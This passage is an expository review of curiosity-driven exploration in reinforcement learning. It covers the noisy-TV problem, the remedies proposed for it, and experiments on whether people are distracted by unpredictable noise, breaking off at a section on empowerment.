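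They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can give an agent a clue to the task. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and loses a life if the ball gets past. An agent that earned a reward of 1 for every moment it stayed alive would score well without any curiosity. Without the signal, the agent sees a lost life only as another change on the screen.

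Burda and colleagues compared four ways of describing a screen. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them, were no better than the two remaining kinds and made training unstable. The inverse-model features of the intrinsic curiosity module and the features of a network with fixed random settings both did well. Curious agents outscored random action in 75 per cent of the Atari games with inverse-model features and in 70 per cent with random features. They stayed ahead for most of the training in 71 and 67 per cent of the games, respectively.

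Random features may do well because they never change, which gives the forward model a steady target, but they were less useful in unfamiliar surroundings. When Burda and colleagues moved agents from the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* to the third, where the colours switch from day to night, earlier training helped only agents that used inverse-model features.

An agent that learned from 2,048 copies of *Super Mario Bros.* at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses without a reward for doing so. A simulated four-legged robot began to walk. When curious agents controlled both sides in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game.

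An agent rewarded only for curiosity can still raise its game score, even though it never receives that score as a reward. In *Breakout*, each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict, so the agent earns curiosity reward and points together. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers create this link on purpose, leading players from one new challenge to the next and giving points along the way. If they are right, games are an unusually favourable test, and success in them is weak evidence that curiosity alone would lead an agent to anything useful in an environment that nobody designed.

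Even in games, pursuing curiosity rewards does not always lead to higher scores. In ordinary one-player *Pong*, the agent's games kept getting longer after its score had levelled off, because it was keeping the ball in play instead of winning. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents scored lower than agents that acted at random. Burda and colleagues attributed such failures either to scoring that has little to do with exploration or to agents that explored badly.

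### Why a curious agent avoids dying

Although nothing punished them for dying, the agents learned to stay alive. Burda and colleagues write that the agent will avoid death "only if it is boring". When a game ends, the player goes back to the beginning, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well, so dying keeps it from the less predictable screens ahead.

In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues compare the agent to a video game player who attempts a risky jump to reach a secret room. If she dies, she has to replay familiar parts, but she can still look forward to other discoveries. An agent that expected to lose all future novelty if it died would be too cautious to jump. They therefore let novelty rewards carry over from one game to the next. They did not carry over points, because an agent could then collect easy points near the start, die on purpose,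 and repeat this forever.

This kind of caution about dying depends on the game restarting somewhere familiar. If each new game began somewhere unfamiliar, dying might be the quickest way to see something new, and the same reward could teach an agent to die as often as possible.

An animal can't restart after dying, and it can't learn from its own death or from the number of its descendants, so it needs punishers that arrive earlier. According to Rolls, genes supply these as separate goals, such as avoiding pain, which compete with any reward for novelty. This competition may explain why Welker's young chimpanzees were slow to approach new objects.

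Artificial agents can have protective goals too. Schmidhuber adds the curiosity reward to an external reward that can be negative, for example when a robot bumps into a wall. He explicitly sets aside the worry that "curiosity may kill the cat". The agents in the 54 environments had no external reward, so they learned to avoid dying only because it led to predictable states, which earned little curiosity reward.

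## Why unpredictable noise distracts curious agents

An agent rewarded for prediction error can learn to avoid dying, but the same reward can also teach it to stand in front of a television showing static. Each frame of static is unpredictable, so the agent keeps receiving a large reward, and nothing it learns reduces that reward. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, though other random events, such as coin tosses, can also cause it.

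### An error that never falls

Suppose an agent tries to predict two lamps, each of which is off (0) or on (1). The first lamp follows a rule that the agent doesn't know yet, and the second is random. The agent starts by predicting 0.5 for both, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens. Once it learns the rule, its error on the first lamp drops to zero. Its error on the second stays at 0.25 because 0.5 was already the best possible prediction.

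The first lamp's error came from epistemic uncertainty, which more data removes, while the second lamp's error comes from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the agent collects. The agent can't tell from an error of 0.25 which kind caused it, and a prediction-error reward is the same for both.

Even a small reward can keep an agent in place if it never runs out. With a discount of γ = 0.99, staying at a lamp that gives a reward of 0.25 per step forever has a value of 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25. Suppose an unexplored room lies 100 familiar steps away and would give a reward of 1 per step for 20 steps before it too became familiar. For an agent at the lamp, visiting the room has a value of only 6.7, or 9.4 if the agent then returns to the lamp. The agent would therefore stay at the lamp even if it knew in advance what rewards the room offered.

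Burda and colleagues point out that a perfect world model would not help, since the agent would then seek out whatever is most random. An environment can also distract the agent without being truly random. For example, a shuffled deck of cards has a fixed order, but an agent that can't see the order will find each card unpredictable.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes noise that is already in the environment, such as a television left on, from noise that the agent triggers by its own actions, such as changing channels with a remote. An agent can move away from the first kind, but it can trigger the second kind wherever it goes. Filters that ignore whatever the agent doesn't influence also fail to remove the second kind, because the agent causes it.

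Researchers often make the controls of Atari games unreliable, so that the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of the new one. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) argue that this randomness can't trap an agent, because it doesn't depend on what the agent does. But the consequences of a repeated action do depend on the agent's behavior. According to OpenAI, unreliable controls make the passage between rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* unpredictable. A repeated step in the middle of a room shifts a few pixels, while at a doorway it can determine which room appears on the screen. An agent can therefore collect more prediction error by staying near doorways.

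### A problem known since 1991

The problem dates back to the first curiosity rewards. In 1991, Schmidhuber introduced a reward for improvement because earlier systems ignored how reliable a world model's predictions are in uncertain environments. He kept to the idea for decades. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006), he observes that babies and scientists lose interest both in what they can already predict and in what they expect to remain unpredictable "despite some effort".

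*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) expresses the same idea in terms of how briefly an observer can describe its data. Static is highly surprising by Shannon's measure, but it has no short description, so there is nothing to discover in it. A familiar pattern is uninteresting because the observer already has a short description of it. Data are interesting when the observer has just noticed a regularity that makes their description shorter.

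Designers went back to rewarding prediction error even though a solution, rewarding improvement in prediction, was known in 1991. Burda and colleagues thought that methods based on improvement took too much computing to use on a large scale. The problem was also easy to miss in games, because most of them contain little randomness.

### The maze with a television

Burda and colleagues noticed no such trap in the games they studied in 2018, so they built one in a simulated 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The maze gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no reward for anything else. Agents trained with only this reward never found the goal. Agents that were also rewarded for curiosity usually learned to reach it every time, whether they used inverse-model features or fixed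 random ones.

The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, though some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training. The reward at the goal may explain this recovery, since it gives an agent that has stumbled on the goal a reason to repeat the route. An agent rewarded only for curiosity would have had no such reason to leave the television.

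OpenAI compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine. It also reports that in a bowling game, a similar attraction probably helped a purely curious agent outplay agents trained on the game's points. The scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike, so the agent had to bowl well to see the flashing.

*Bank Heist*, another Atari game, contains an unintended trap for curious agents. The player drives through a maze, robbing banks and avoiding the police, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent with inverse-model features explored at first, but then kept driving in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the explosions nor the new positions of the banks.

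### Changing what the agent predicts

Inverse-model features were meant to filter out anything that doesn't help identify the agent's last action, such as leaves outside a window. But if one action changes the channel on a television, a new picture is the best evidence that the agent took that action, so training pushes the features to include the television.

Random network distillation seemed to avoid the problem. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in what is being predicted, a predictor that is too simple or lacks information, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first is a sign of novelty. Their method removes the second and third causes because the target network never changes and the predictor has the same design as the target. OpenAI announced that the method was "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

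Mavor-Parker and colleagues showed that noise can distract agents that use random network distillation. In MiniGrid, a collection of simple worlds made of rooms and doors, they made one otherwise useless action replace about half of the agent's view with random values. The agents explored well without this noise but poorly with it. They were also distracted in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, where an extra action replaced the game screen with a random photograph.

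A fixed target gives each picture one right answer, but it doesn't limit the number of pictures. A source of noise can keep producing pictures that the predictor has never seen. The predictor's errors on them come from too little training data, which is the only cause of error that Burda and colleagues wanted to keep, so each frame of static counts as new by their standard.

### Subtracting the noise

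The repair that Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose is to estimate how noisy each outcome is and deduct this from the reward. Their network predicts both the next screen and the variance of its own prediction, and the agent receives

r = squared error − η × predicted variance

where η (eta) sets the size of the deduction. For the random lamp, the error and the variance are both 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is zero. A network could make every error look like noise by predicting an enormous variance, so the training includes a penalty on high predictions.

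Agents with this reward explored MiniGrid almost as well with the noisy action as without it. In *Super Mario Bros.*, when the extra action filled the screen with random pixels, it was the only method tested that didn't fail badly. In *Bank Heist*, some agents learned not to rob banks, because the police left them free to explore if they didn't.

The weakness is that the designer has to choose the strength of the penalty. In one MiniGrid test, agents with a weak penalty found 100 new states without noise and 92 with it. When the penalty was ten times stronger, they found 85 without noise and 5 with it. In *Super Mario Bros.*, of the five settings tested, the one that took the agent farthest without noise (a distance of 1,092) did worst with noise (451). A designer would therefore need to know how noisy an environment is before putting the agent in it. The variance estimates are also least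 reliable in unfamiliar places, which a curious agent is meant to explore.

### Disagreement and imagined plans

Rewarding disagreement between several models removes the need to subtract noise from the reward, because once the models have all learned the average outcome, their predictions no longer differ. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, call this approach immune to noise "by construction".

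But until the models all predict that average, they can disagree about static too, and a noise source with very many possible pictures can delay agreement for a long time. The ensembles that Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested withstood the noise in MiniGrid but not in *Super Mario Bros.*, where random pixels hurt performance considerably more than random photographs did.

Joseph and colleagues also address a different waste of effort. Their agent uses its world model to imagine about 15 steps ahead and chooses actions by the reward it expects along the way. With plain disagreement as the reward, a plan can collect payment 15 times for probing the same gap in the agent's knowledge. Their reward, Conditional Information Gain, deducts whatever the earlier steps of the plan would already have revealed:

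r = log(disagreement + noise level − overlap with earlier steps)

Suppose the models disagree by 1 at each of two steps, and the noise level is 0.1. If the agent explores an unrelated gap at the second step, the overlap is zero and the reward for that step is log 1.1, or 0.10. If it explores the same gap as at the first step, the overlap is 1/1.1 = 0.91 and the reward is log 0.19, or −1.66.

The researchers tested this reward on twelve tasks, five of which had noise that the agent could trigger. In the three noisy MiniGrid tasks, only agents using this reward or plain disagreement kept succeeding, while the performance of five other methods, including random network distillation, dropped to nearly zero. This reward had the highest average score across all twelve tasks, and its estimated chance of outperforming any given other method on a randomly chosen task was above 0.79.

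Much of the gain came from avoiding repetition. In one MiniGrid task without noise, the new reward led to about ten times as many successes as plain disagreement. In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, noise reduced the area that agents with plain disagreement covered, so disagreement was not completely immune to noise in practice. A rival method beat Conditional Information Gain on a noisy puzzle, and the researchers can't explain why. Conditional Information Gain also needs an ensemble, here of five models, and the extra calculations grow with the cube of the plan's length, which could make long plans impractical.

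### Rewarding improvement

Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that Hou and colleagues propose, returns to Schmidhuber's idea with two neural networks. The first is a world model that predicts the next observation. The second, the error model, predicts how large the world model's error was before its latest update. It learns from a short queue of recent errors, and the agent receives no curiosity reward until the queue is full. After that the reward is

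r = g(o, a) − log MSE

Here g(o, a) is the error model's output for observation o and action a, and MSE is the mean squared error the current world model has just made. The error model predicts the logarithm of the error, so the two terms are comparable.

If the old world model typically made an error of 0.4 in this situation and the new one makes an error of 0.2, the reward is log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69. Cutting the error from 0.04 to 0.02 gives the same reward, because the reward depends only on the ratio of the two errors. At the random lamp, the old and new errors are both 0.25, so the reward is zero.

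Why not keep a copy of the old world model and run it on the same observation? Hou and colleagues prove that a comparison with one earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. An average over earlier errors avoids this, and they link the resulting reward to information gain by a theorem:

r ≥ IG / c

IG is the information gain about the world model's correct settings, and c is a positive constant. For n independent observations with bell-curve noise, c equals n/2, so 100 observations with an information gain of 5 guarantee a reward of at least 0.1. By the theorem, zero information gain also means zero reward, and the reverse holds if any change in error changes how probable the data are.

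Hou and colleagues' lower bound guarantees a large reward when the information gain is large, but a large reward could still come with little information gain. The bound therefore doesn't establish that the two rise together, which their term "monotone indicator" suggests. The theory also assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere, and a television in one corner of a maze breaks that assumption. In addition, the theorem averages over the agent's beliefs about its world model, while the program averages over recent errors. Support for the method therefore comes mostly from its experiments.

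The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to the identical picture, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both were similar from the beginning and reached zero after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtracting method took about 400 steps, and until then its rewards for the two kinds of picture differed. A third method, EDT, which rewards states unlike those in the agent's recent memory, kept giving higher rewards for the random digits throughout training.

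In a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 possible positions, agents explored with no reward except curiosity. One version had no added noise, another had a wall of flickering pixels, and in the third, the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,348 positions on average across the three versions, compared with 1,252 for the next best method. In the maze without noise, EDT did slightly better than Learning Progress Monitoring.

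The Atari tests also included an idle action that displayed random photographs. Learning Progress Monitoring did best in four of six games. Noise lowered its score in *Space Invaders* by 3.9 per cent, while the method that had scored highest without noise lost its entire score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, its agent reached meaningful scores within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million.

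A simpler test shows most clearly how noise harms exploration. Each agent controls a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and its score is the share of 100 combinations of position and speed it reaches. In the noisy version, an extra action freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers.

| Method | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
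| Disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Subtracting noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Inverse-model features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Without noise, disagreement and inverse-model features did better than Learning Progress Monitoring. With noise, Learning Progress Monitoring did better than disagreement, but this lead is uncertain because each result averages only five runs and the method's coverage varied by about 15 percentage points between runs. Subtracting noise did badly in both versions, although it had done well in its inventors' tests. Results like these may depend heavily on who chooses the task and the settings.

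### Learning where the noise floor is

In a noisy world, improvement measured after a single update can be worse than no curiosity at all. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a more ambitious reward, which pays the agent for every reduction in error across everything it has seen so far. Calculating this directly would mean testing the world model on the agent's whole history at every step, but most of the terms cancel. If the error on one observation goes from 6 to 5, then to 3, and finally to 2, the improvements of 1, 2 and 1 add up to 6 − 2 = 4. If the agent doesn't discount later rewards, it can therefore receive the whole amount at once:

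r = present error − final error

The final error is the noise floor, the error that will remain when the world model has learned all it can. The agent can't know the noise floor in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors that remain after each update. This formula reduces to Schmidhuber's early reward for raw error if we assume the noise floor is zero, and to his reward for one-step improvement if we assume a single update reaches the floor.

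Bhaskara and Wang tested the idea on a 30 by 30 grid. Each cell in one half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other showed a new random pattern at every visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which gives a noise floor of √200 × 0.5 = 7.07. The table gives the world model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps.

| Reward | Error on learnable cells |
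|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 |
| Number of visits | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error ended with an error of 7.11, about what it would get by guessing 0.5 for every pixel, so it had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of its world. Random network distillation did well when it received the agent's position, but almost as badly as prediction error when it received the pixels. This supports the view that it does badly because the supply of new images never ends.

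The grid suits random movement because no walls keep the agent out of the learnable half, so beating random movement there is a fair achievement. But Bhaskara and Wang left out ensembles, and the method has not yet been shown to work on images from games or cameras.

### Noise and difficult patterns

The critic's noise estimate for the random cells came within 5 per cent of the true noise floor by step 400. Its estimate for the learnable cells rose for about 500 steps, because the world model still made large errors there even after an update and the critic wrongly counted those errors as noise. The estimate fell later.

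No formula for intrinsic reward can prevent this distraction entirely. Suppose a lamp repeats a fixed but irregular sequence of 20 flashes and pauses. During the first 20 steps, an observer cannot distinguish it from a lamp that flashes at random. An agent that gives up after 15 steps will never discover the pattern, but an agent that watches long enough to discover it will waste the same amount of time on every lamp that really is random. If the agent waits for 20 steps, it will still miss a sequence that takes 30 steps to repeat.

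An agent rewarded for improvement is especially likely to mistake a difficult subject for noise, because its predictions may not improve for a long time. What counts as noise also depends on the learner. Bhaskara and Wang note that a limited world model's final error includes error from patterns it is too small to learn, and they see an advantage in ignoring those patterns. This saves effort, but an agent that later received a larger world model would have to revise its old error estimates before it returned to what it had dismissed.

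### A proxy for learning

An agent that stays in front of a television showing unpredictable noise is doing what its reward encourages. Designers want the agent to learn about its world, but they can't easily measure learning, so they reward prediction error. This usually leads the agent to places where there is something to learn, but when it doesn't, the agent still follows the reward. Burda and colleagues write that an agent that controls a source of randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress". A better reinforcement learning algorithm would not solve this problem, because it would maximize the same reward and find the television sooner.

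Each repair replaces prediction error with a closer proxy for learning, but that proxy can still fail. An agent rewarded for disagreement among its models gains from anything that keeps their predictions different, even if the models have nothing left to learn. Bhaskara and Wang point out that when the reward depends only on the agent's latest observation, the agent has no incentive to preserve what its world model has already learned. An agent rewarded for improving its model could then be rewarded twice for the same room, by forgetting it and learning it again.

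## Whether people are distracted by noise too

People soon tire of watching static, and many researchers have taken this to mean that natural curiosity does not have the noisy-TV problem. Schmidhuber, for example, has remarked that babies and scientists lose interest in what they expect to remain unpredictable. If they are right, people must be seeking something other than prediction error, perhaps learning progress.

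But static is an odd example of noise, because its frames look much alike to a human viewer, who can do nothing to change them. The agent in Burda and colleagues' maze could change the channel and see a different picture each time. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, gave people a task closer to changing channels.

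### A random region with no prize in it

As in Xu and colleagues' earlier experiment, participants saw an image with discs below it, and clicking on a disc could bring up another image. This time there were three discs and 61 images. Three images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Six others formed a path to the goals, and two were traps that led back to the start of the path.

The remaining 50 images made up a random region. On the fourth image of the path, one disc led to any of the 50 with equal probability. Inside the region, two discs led to another of the 50 at random, and the third led back to the path. The exit disc was the same on every image so that nobody would get lost. Everyone entered the region at least once, because the program attached the random outcome to whichever disc a participant clicked first on the fourth image.

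Participants had to find one of three goals five times and earned its value each time. They knew what the goals looked like and what they were worth, but not how the images were connected or whether chance played a part. Everyone kept reaching the same goal, because the last step of the path had only about a one in a hundred million chance of leading to another. The random region contained no goals.

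The researchers recruited 63 people and analysed data from 57. The reachable goal was worth 2 francs for 21 of them, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17, so they had different incentives to keep searching. Someone who returned to the 2-franc goal every time earned 10 francs, but would have earned 18 by finding the 4-franc goal in the second round and returning to it from then on. Someone who had already found the 4-franc goal could not earn more by searching further.

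During the first search, participants learned to avoid the traps but not the random region. The share of their clicks in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points between the first and second halves of the search, and the share in the random region rose by about as much. In later rounds, when their goal was worth less, they tended to take longer to return to it and spent more of that time in the random region.

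The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter over the last four rounds. A Bayesian test favoured no change over a trend by 3.7 to 1, which is only moderate evidence. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that it made sense for this group to keep searching. But its members could have worked out that the images in the region followed one another at random, and they kept exploring it anyway.

Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random region, which money can't explain. This is the clearest evidence that people aren't immune to distraction by noise, although it comes from only some members of a group of 17. The true number may be higher, because the researchers excluded four people, three of them from the 4-franc group, for taking more than three times their group's average number of clicks after the first round. They treated this as a sign of inattention, but someone thoroughly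 distracted by the random region would show the same clicking pattern.

### Whether they knew the way back

Participants may have wandered into the random region because they hadn't learned the route to the goal. To check this, the researchers gave each person a sheet at the end of the experiment showing the path, the traps, the goals, one image from the random region and one image that had never appeared. They asked participants to draw the connections.

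The researchers excluded the goals from the scoring, which left 37 possible links, 13 of them real. A participant's score was the share of real links they drew minus the share of false links they drew, so a perfect map would score 1 and random drawing would score about 0. The average was about 0.56 in the 2-franc group, 0.51 in the 3-franc group and 0.44 in the 4-franc group. At least 75 per cent of participants drew each link on the route from the traps to the last image before the goal, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route.

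About 28 per cent also connected the image from the random region to the right place on the path, and half of them had never gone directly from one to the other. Nobody connected the unfamiliar image to that place. The participants who made the right connection had therefore learned something general about the region, beyond the steps they had taken.

The group that explored the random region most also drew the best maps, so not knowing the route is a poor explanation for its behaviour. But participants drew the maps after the fifth round, so the maps can't show how well they knew the route in the second round. The maps also don't show what participants believed about the region. Someone who knew the way to the 2-franc goal perfectly could still have suspected that the 4-franc goal was somewhere among the 50 images.

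### Which reward fits the choices

Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four models of a learner that seeks money. In three of them, the learner also sought an intrinsic reward (novelty, surprise or information gain). In the fourth, it sought only money, but could start out expecting untried actions to pay well. In the first three, the learner separately learned how much money and how much intrinsic reward each click would lead to, then weighed the two. The weights could differ between the three groups of participants, since people whose goal paid less had more reason to explore.

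All three intrinsic rewards can draw a learner into the random region, but only an information seeker should eventually lose interest in it. The region's images stay surprising, and they also stay novel because each appears so rarely. A hundred clicks in the region show each image about twice, while a hundred clicks on the path show each of its six images about 17 times.

The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Novelty seeking was the best model for most people, followed by information gain, and novelty seeking was also the best model within each of the three groups. It reproduced 43 statistics of people's choices most accurately, although surprise and information gain roughly reproduced several of the main patterns. The experiment was not preregistered, but a poster by Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2023), *Novelty drives human exploration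 even when it is suboptimal*, labels simulations of all three kinds of seeker as predictions made before the data.

The novelty model predicted just over 40 per cent of clicks in the first round and over 60 per cent in the fifth, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It did only a little better than guessing in the first round, when everyone had to explore. The figure for the last round may be higher partly because it is easy to predict that someone will return to a goal they know.

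The models with an intrinsic reward had 27 adjustable parameters. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their approach as a way to summarise thousands of clicks with about 30 numbers, and say they can't confidently claim that the novelty model reflects what goes on in people's minds. They also didn't test a model rewarded for learning progress, though they expect their conclusion to hold for it because learning progress, like information gain, vanishes with experience. Other experiments have tested learning progress directly.

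### People choosing what to learn

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed the choices of 382 people who played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. Players guessed which of two foods a monster liked and then saw whether they were right. In the easiest family, the monsters varied in one feature, which determined which food they liked. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, the program picked the answer at random every time, so there was nothing to learn.

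After 15 required guesses on each family, players made 250 more on whichever families they liked. The researchers asked 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families and told them to expect a test. The other 186 had no goal except to finish. The table shows the share of free choices that went to each family.

| What determined the answer | Asked to learn (%) | No learning goal (%) |
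|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6 | 33.0 |
| One feature, with another that was irrelevant | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| A combination of two features | 23.2 | 22.2 |
| Chance | 36.9 | 23.4 |

Players who were trying to learn spent more guesses on the random family, which was unlearnable, than on any other. A low success rate can look like room for improvement, and their instructions gave them reason to think that every family followed a rule. Players without a learning goal chose the random family about as often as they would have by chance, so they didn't avoid it either.

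Ten and colleagues then modelled how attractive each family was to each player:

U = w₁ × success rate + w₂ × learning progress

The success rate covers the player's last 15 guesses on that family, and learning progress is the change in success between the earlier and later parts of those 15. The weights w₁ and w₂ can be positive or negative. This model, which uses both measures, explained choices better than models that used only one for 71 per cent of the players asked to learn and 74 per cent of the others.

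This shows that progress affects people's choices, but not that most people seek it, since a player with a negative weight on progress (w₂) avoids families in which they are improving. The average weight was close to zero in both groups (0.08 and 0.06), but it varied widely between individuals (standard deviation about 0.64).

Seeking progress did help players learn. Ten and colleagues found that 64 per cent of players who mainly chose families where they were making progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of players who mainly chose families where their success rate was low. The second group spent more of its time on the random family.

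But even a player who seeks progress can mistake luck for learning. When someone makes 15 guesses, each with a 50 per cent chance of being right, the success rates in the first and second halves typically differ by about 26 percentage points by chance alone.

People may also be poor judges of their own progress. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space* (Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb, 2014), 52 adults each played at least 70 short computer games, pressing a key whenever a moving dot crossed a line. They chose each game from a set of 7 or 64, which differed in the speed of the dots. Players generally began with slow games and moved to faster ones. Most players with 64 choices tried even the fastest games, where they caught only about 10 per cent of the dots.

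At the end, the researchers asked some players to rate how much they had improved at five of the games. The ratings barely correlated with actual improvement (0.10) or with how often people had chosen a game (−0.06), but they correlated fairly strongly with average success (0.58). This is weak evidence against learning progress as an explanation, because players hardly improved at these games and had little progress to notice.

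These players didn't simply seek novelty either. Some of them could ask for a new pattern of dots at the same speed, and they tended to do so for games they already played well. When they repeated a harder game, they usually kept the same pattern, as someone who wanted to practise would.

### Progress and novelty in the same game

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) calculated learning progress from people's guesses rather than relying on ratings. Their 55 participants played hide-and-seek with three cartoon characters, clicking on a hedge where they thought a character would reappear. One character's hiding places were widely scattered around a spot that seldom moved. Another stayed close to a spot that moved often, and the third was in between. Players could switch characters whenever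 they liked and earned nothing for good guesses.

Players' guesses improved for two of the characters but not for the widely scattered one, which they also liked least. Players were about 12 per cent less likely to leave a character at any given moment if their recent progress was one standard deviation higher. When they switched, a rise of one standard deviation in expected progress increased the odds of choosing a character by 27 per cent, while the same rise in novelty increased them by 139 per cent. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on.

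Poli and colleagues' results support the claim that learning progress influences when people leave and where they go next, though novelty has more influence on where they go, at least early on. This claim is more modest than their conclusion that people explore to maximise learning progress. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found that 102 four-year-olds playing a similar game also preferred characters that were more novel and offered more learning progress.

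Researchers still disagree about how to measure progress. In the 2022 experiment, it was the previous error minus the present one. If a character moves to a new spot and a player's error rises from 0.1 to 0.5, progress is −0.4, which counts as a reason to leave just when there is something new to learn. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for ignoring the minus sign, so the same rise would count as 0.4. But errors on a purely random source also rise and fall, and without the minus sign these changes no longer cancel out. The new formula could therefore reward noise unless the learner averages its errors first.

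### Infants and intermediate surprise

Infants also look away from some kinds of unpredictability. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven to eight months a box on a screen that repeatedly opened to reveal either a toy or nothing. The toy appeared more often in some sequences than in others, and each sequence ended when the infant looked away for more than a second. The researchers used an ideal-observer model to calculate how surprising each event was, given what the infant had already seen.

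The infants were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away from events with about 1.25 bits of surprise, or a probability of about 42 per cent. The effect was small and only just statistically significant. In a second experiment, 30 infants watched toys pop up from behind three boxes, and the effect was considerably larger.

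*Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* describes a common explanation for such preferences, that moderately complex things are easiest to learn from. But Kidd and colleagues measured surprise, not learning. A toy that appears at random half the time keeps producing about 1 bit of surprise, close to the level the infants preferred. So a preference for intermediate surprise could turn infants away from static, which is extremely unpredictable, but not from milder noise.

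### Whether the findings conflict

The experiments can be reconciled if people seek different intrinsic rewards in different situations. Modirshanechi and colleagues' participants were looking for money, and most of them knew that a better goal existed. Similarly, a person looking for lost keys checks the drawers they haven't opened yet, whether or not they expect to learn anything from them. The people playing with monsters or hide-and-seek characters had nothing to find and could only get better at guessing.

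The kind of noise also differed. Each click in the random region could bring up any of 50 distinct images. The monsters in the unlearnable family varied in only two features, so they soon became familiar, and only the right answer remained unpredictable. Someone who seeks novelty would therefore keep clicking in the random region but lose interest in the monsters.

The same reasoning could explain why people don't watch static. If people see similar frames as the same, static becomes familiar within seconds, even though nobody can predict its pixels. In that case, boredom with static isn't evidence that people track learning progress, because a novelty seeker with human eyesight would get bored too. Random network distillation, by contrast, can treat every frame of static as new.

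None of these experiments let people choose between noise and something learnable that was equally novel. The random region had no learnable region to compare it with. In the monster game, a family's novelty depended only on how often the player had already chosen it, so Ten and colleagues considered it circular to explain choices by novelty. A better test would put two regions of 50 images side by side, one showing them in random order and the other in a fixed order. Someone seeking novelty would like both equally, while someone seeking learning progress would come to prefer the ordered region until they had learned it.

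In their 2023 review of curiosity research, Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest that people may combine several intrinsic rewards and weight them differently from task to task, because the best way to explore depends on the task. This would reconcile the findings, but a theory with adjustable weights can fit almost any result unless it predicts how the weights will change.

People are not entirely immune to the noisy-TV problem. Those who hoped for a better prize, or who believed there was a rule to find, spent much of their time on noise. It trapped them less completely than it traps some artificial agents, since 61 of the 63 people in the random-region experiment found a goal all five times. However, money gave them a reason to leave the noise, which an agent rewarded only for curiosity lacks.

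### The comparison with endless scrolling

Modirshanechi and colleagues compare their random region to social media, where people keep scrolling to new videos although they have other things to do. They see similar behavior in the participants who kept exploring even though they knew the way to the 4-franc goal. In both cases, a small action brings up something different that the person can't exactly predict.

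This is only an analogy, since the experiment did not involve social media or measure how much anyone used it. The 50 images offered only variety, but a video may be funny or useful, or come from a friend, so people may keep scrolling for reasons unrelated to novelty. Platforms also choose videos they expect a viewer to like, whereas the random region worked the same way for every participant.

Scrolling also differs from the experiment in what people give up. Participants had come to the laboratory to do the task, and extra clicks took only their time, whereas someone scrolling at midnight is giving up sleep. Modirshanechi and colleagues deliberately gave clicking no other downside so that the task would stay close to the noisy-TV problem in machine learning. Researchers could test the analogy directly by checking whether the people who linger in the random region also scroll for longest,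 and whether a small charge for each click would make them stop.

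## Empowerment as a reward for control

People clicking through the random region of 50 images could bring up a new picture whenever they liked but couldn't choose which one, so they had plenty of novelty and very little control. An animal that explores might want control itself, the ability to make things happen.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed empowerment as a measure of an agent's ability to control its environment. They summarise the behaviour it encourages as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

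### Measuring control in bits

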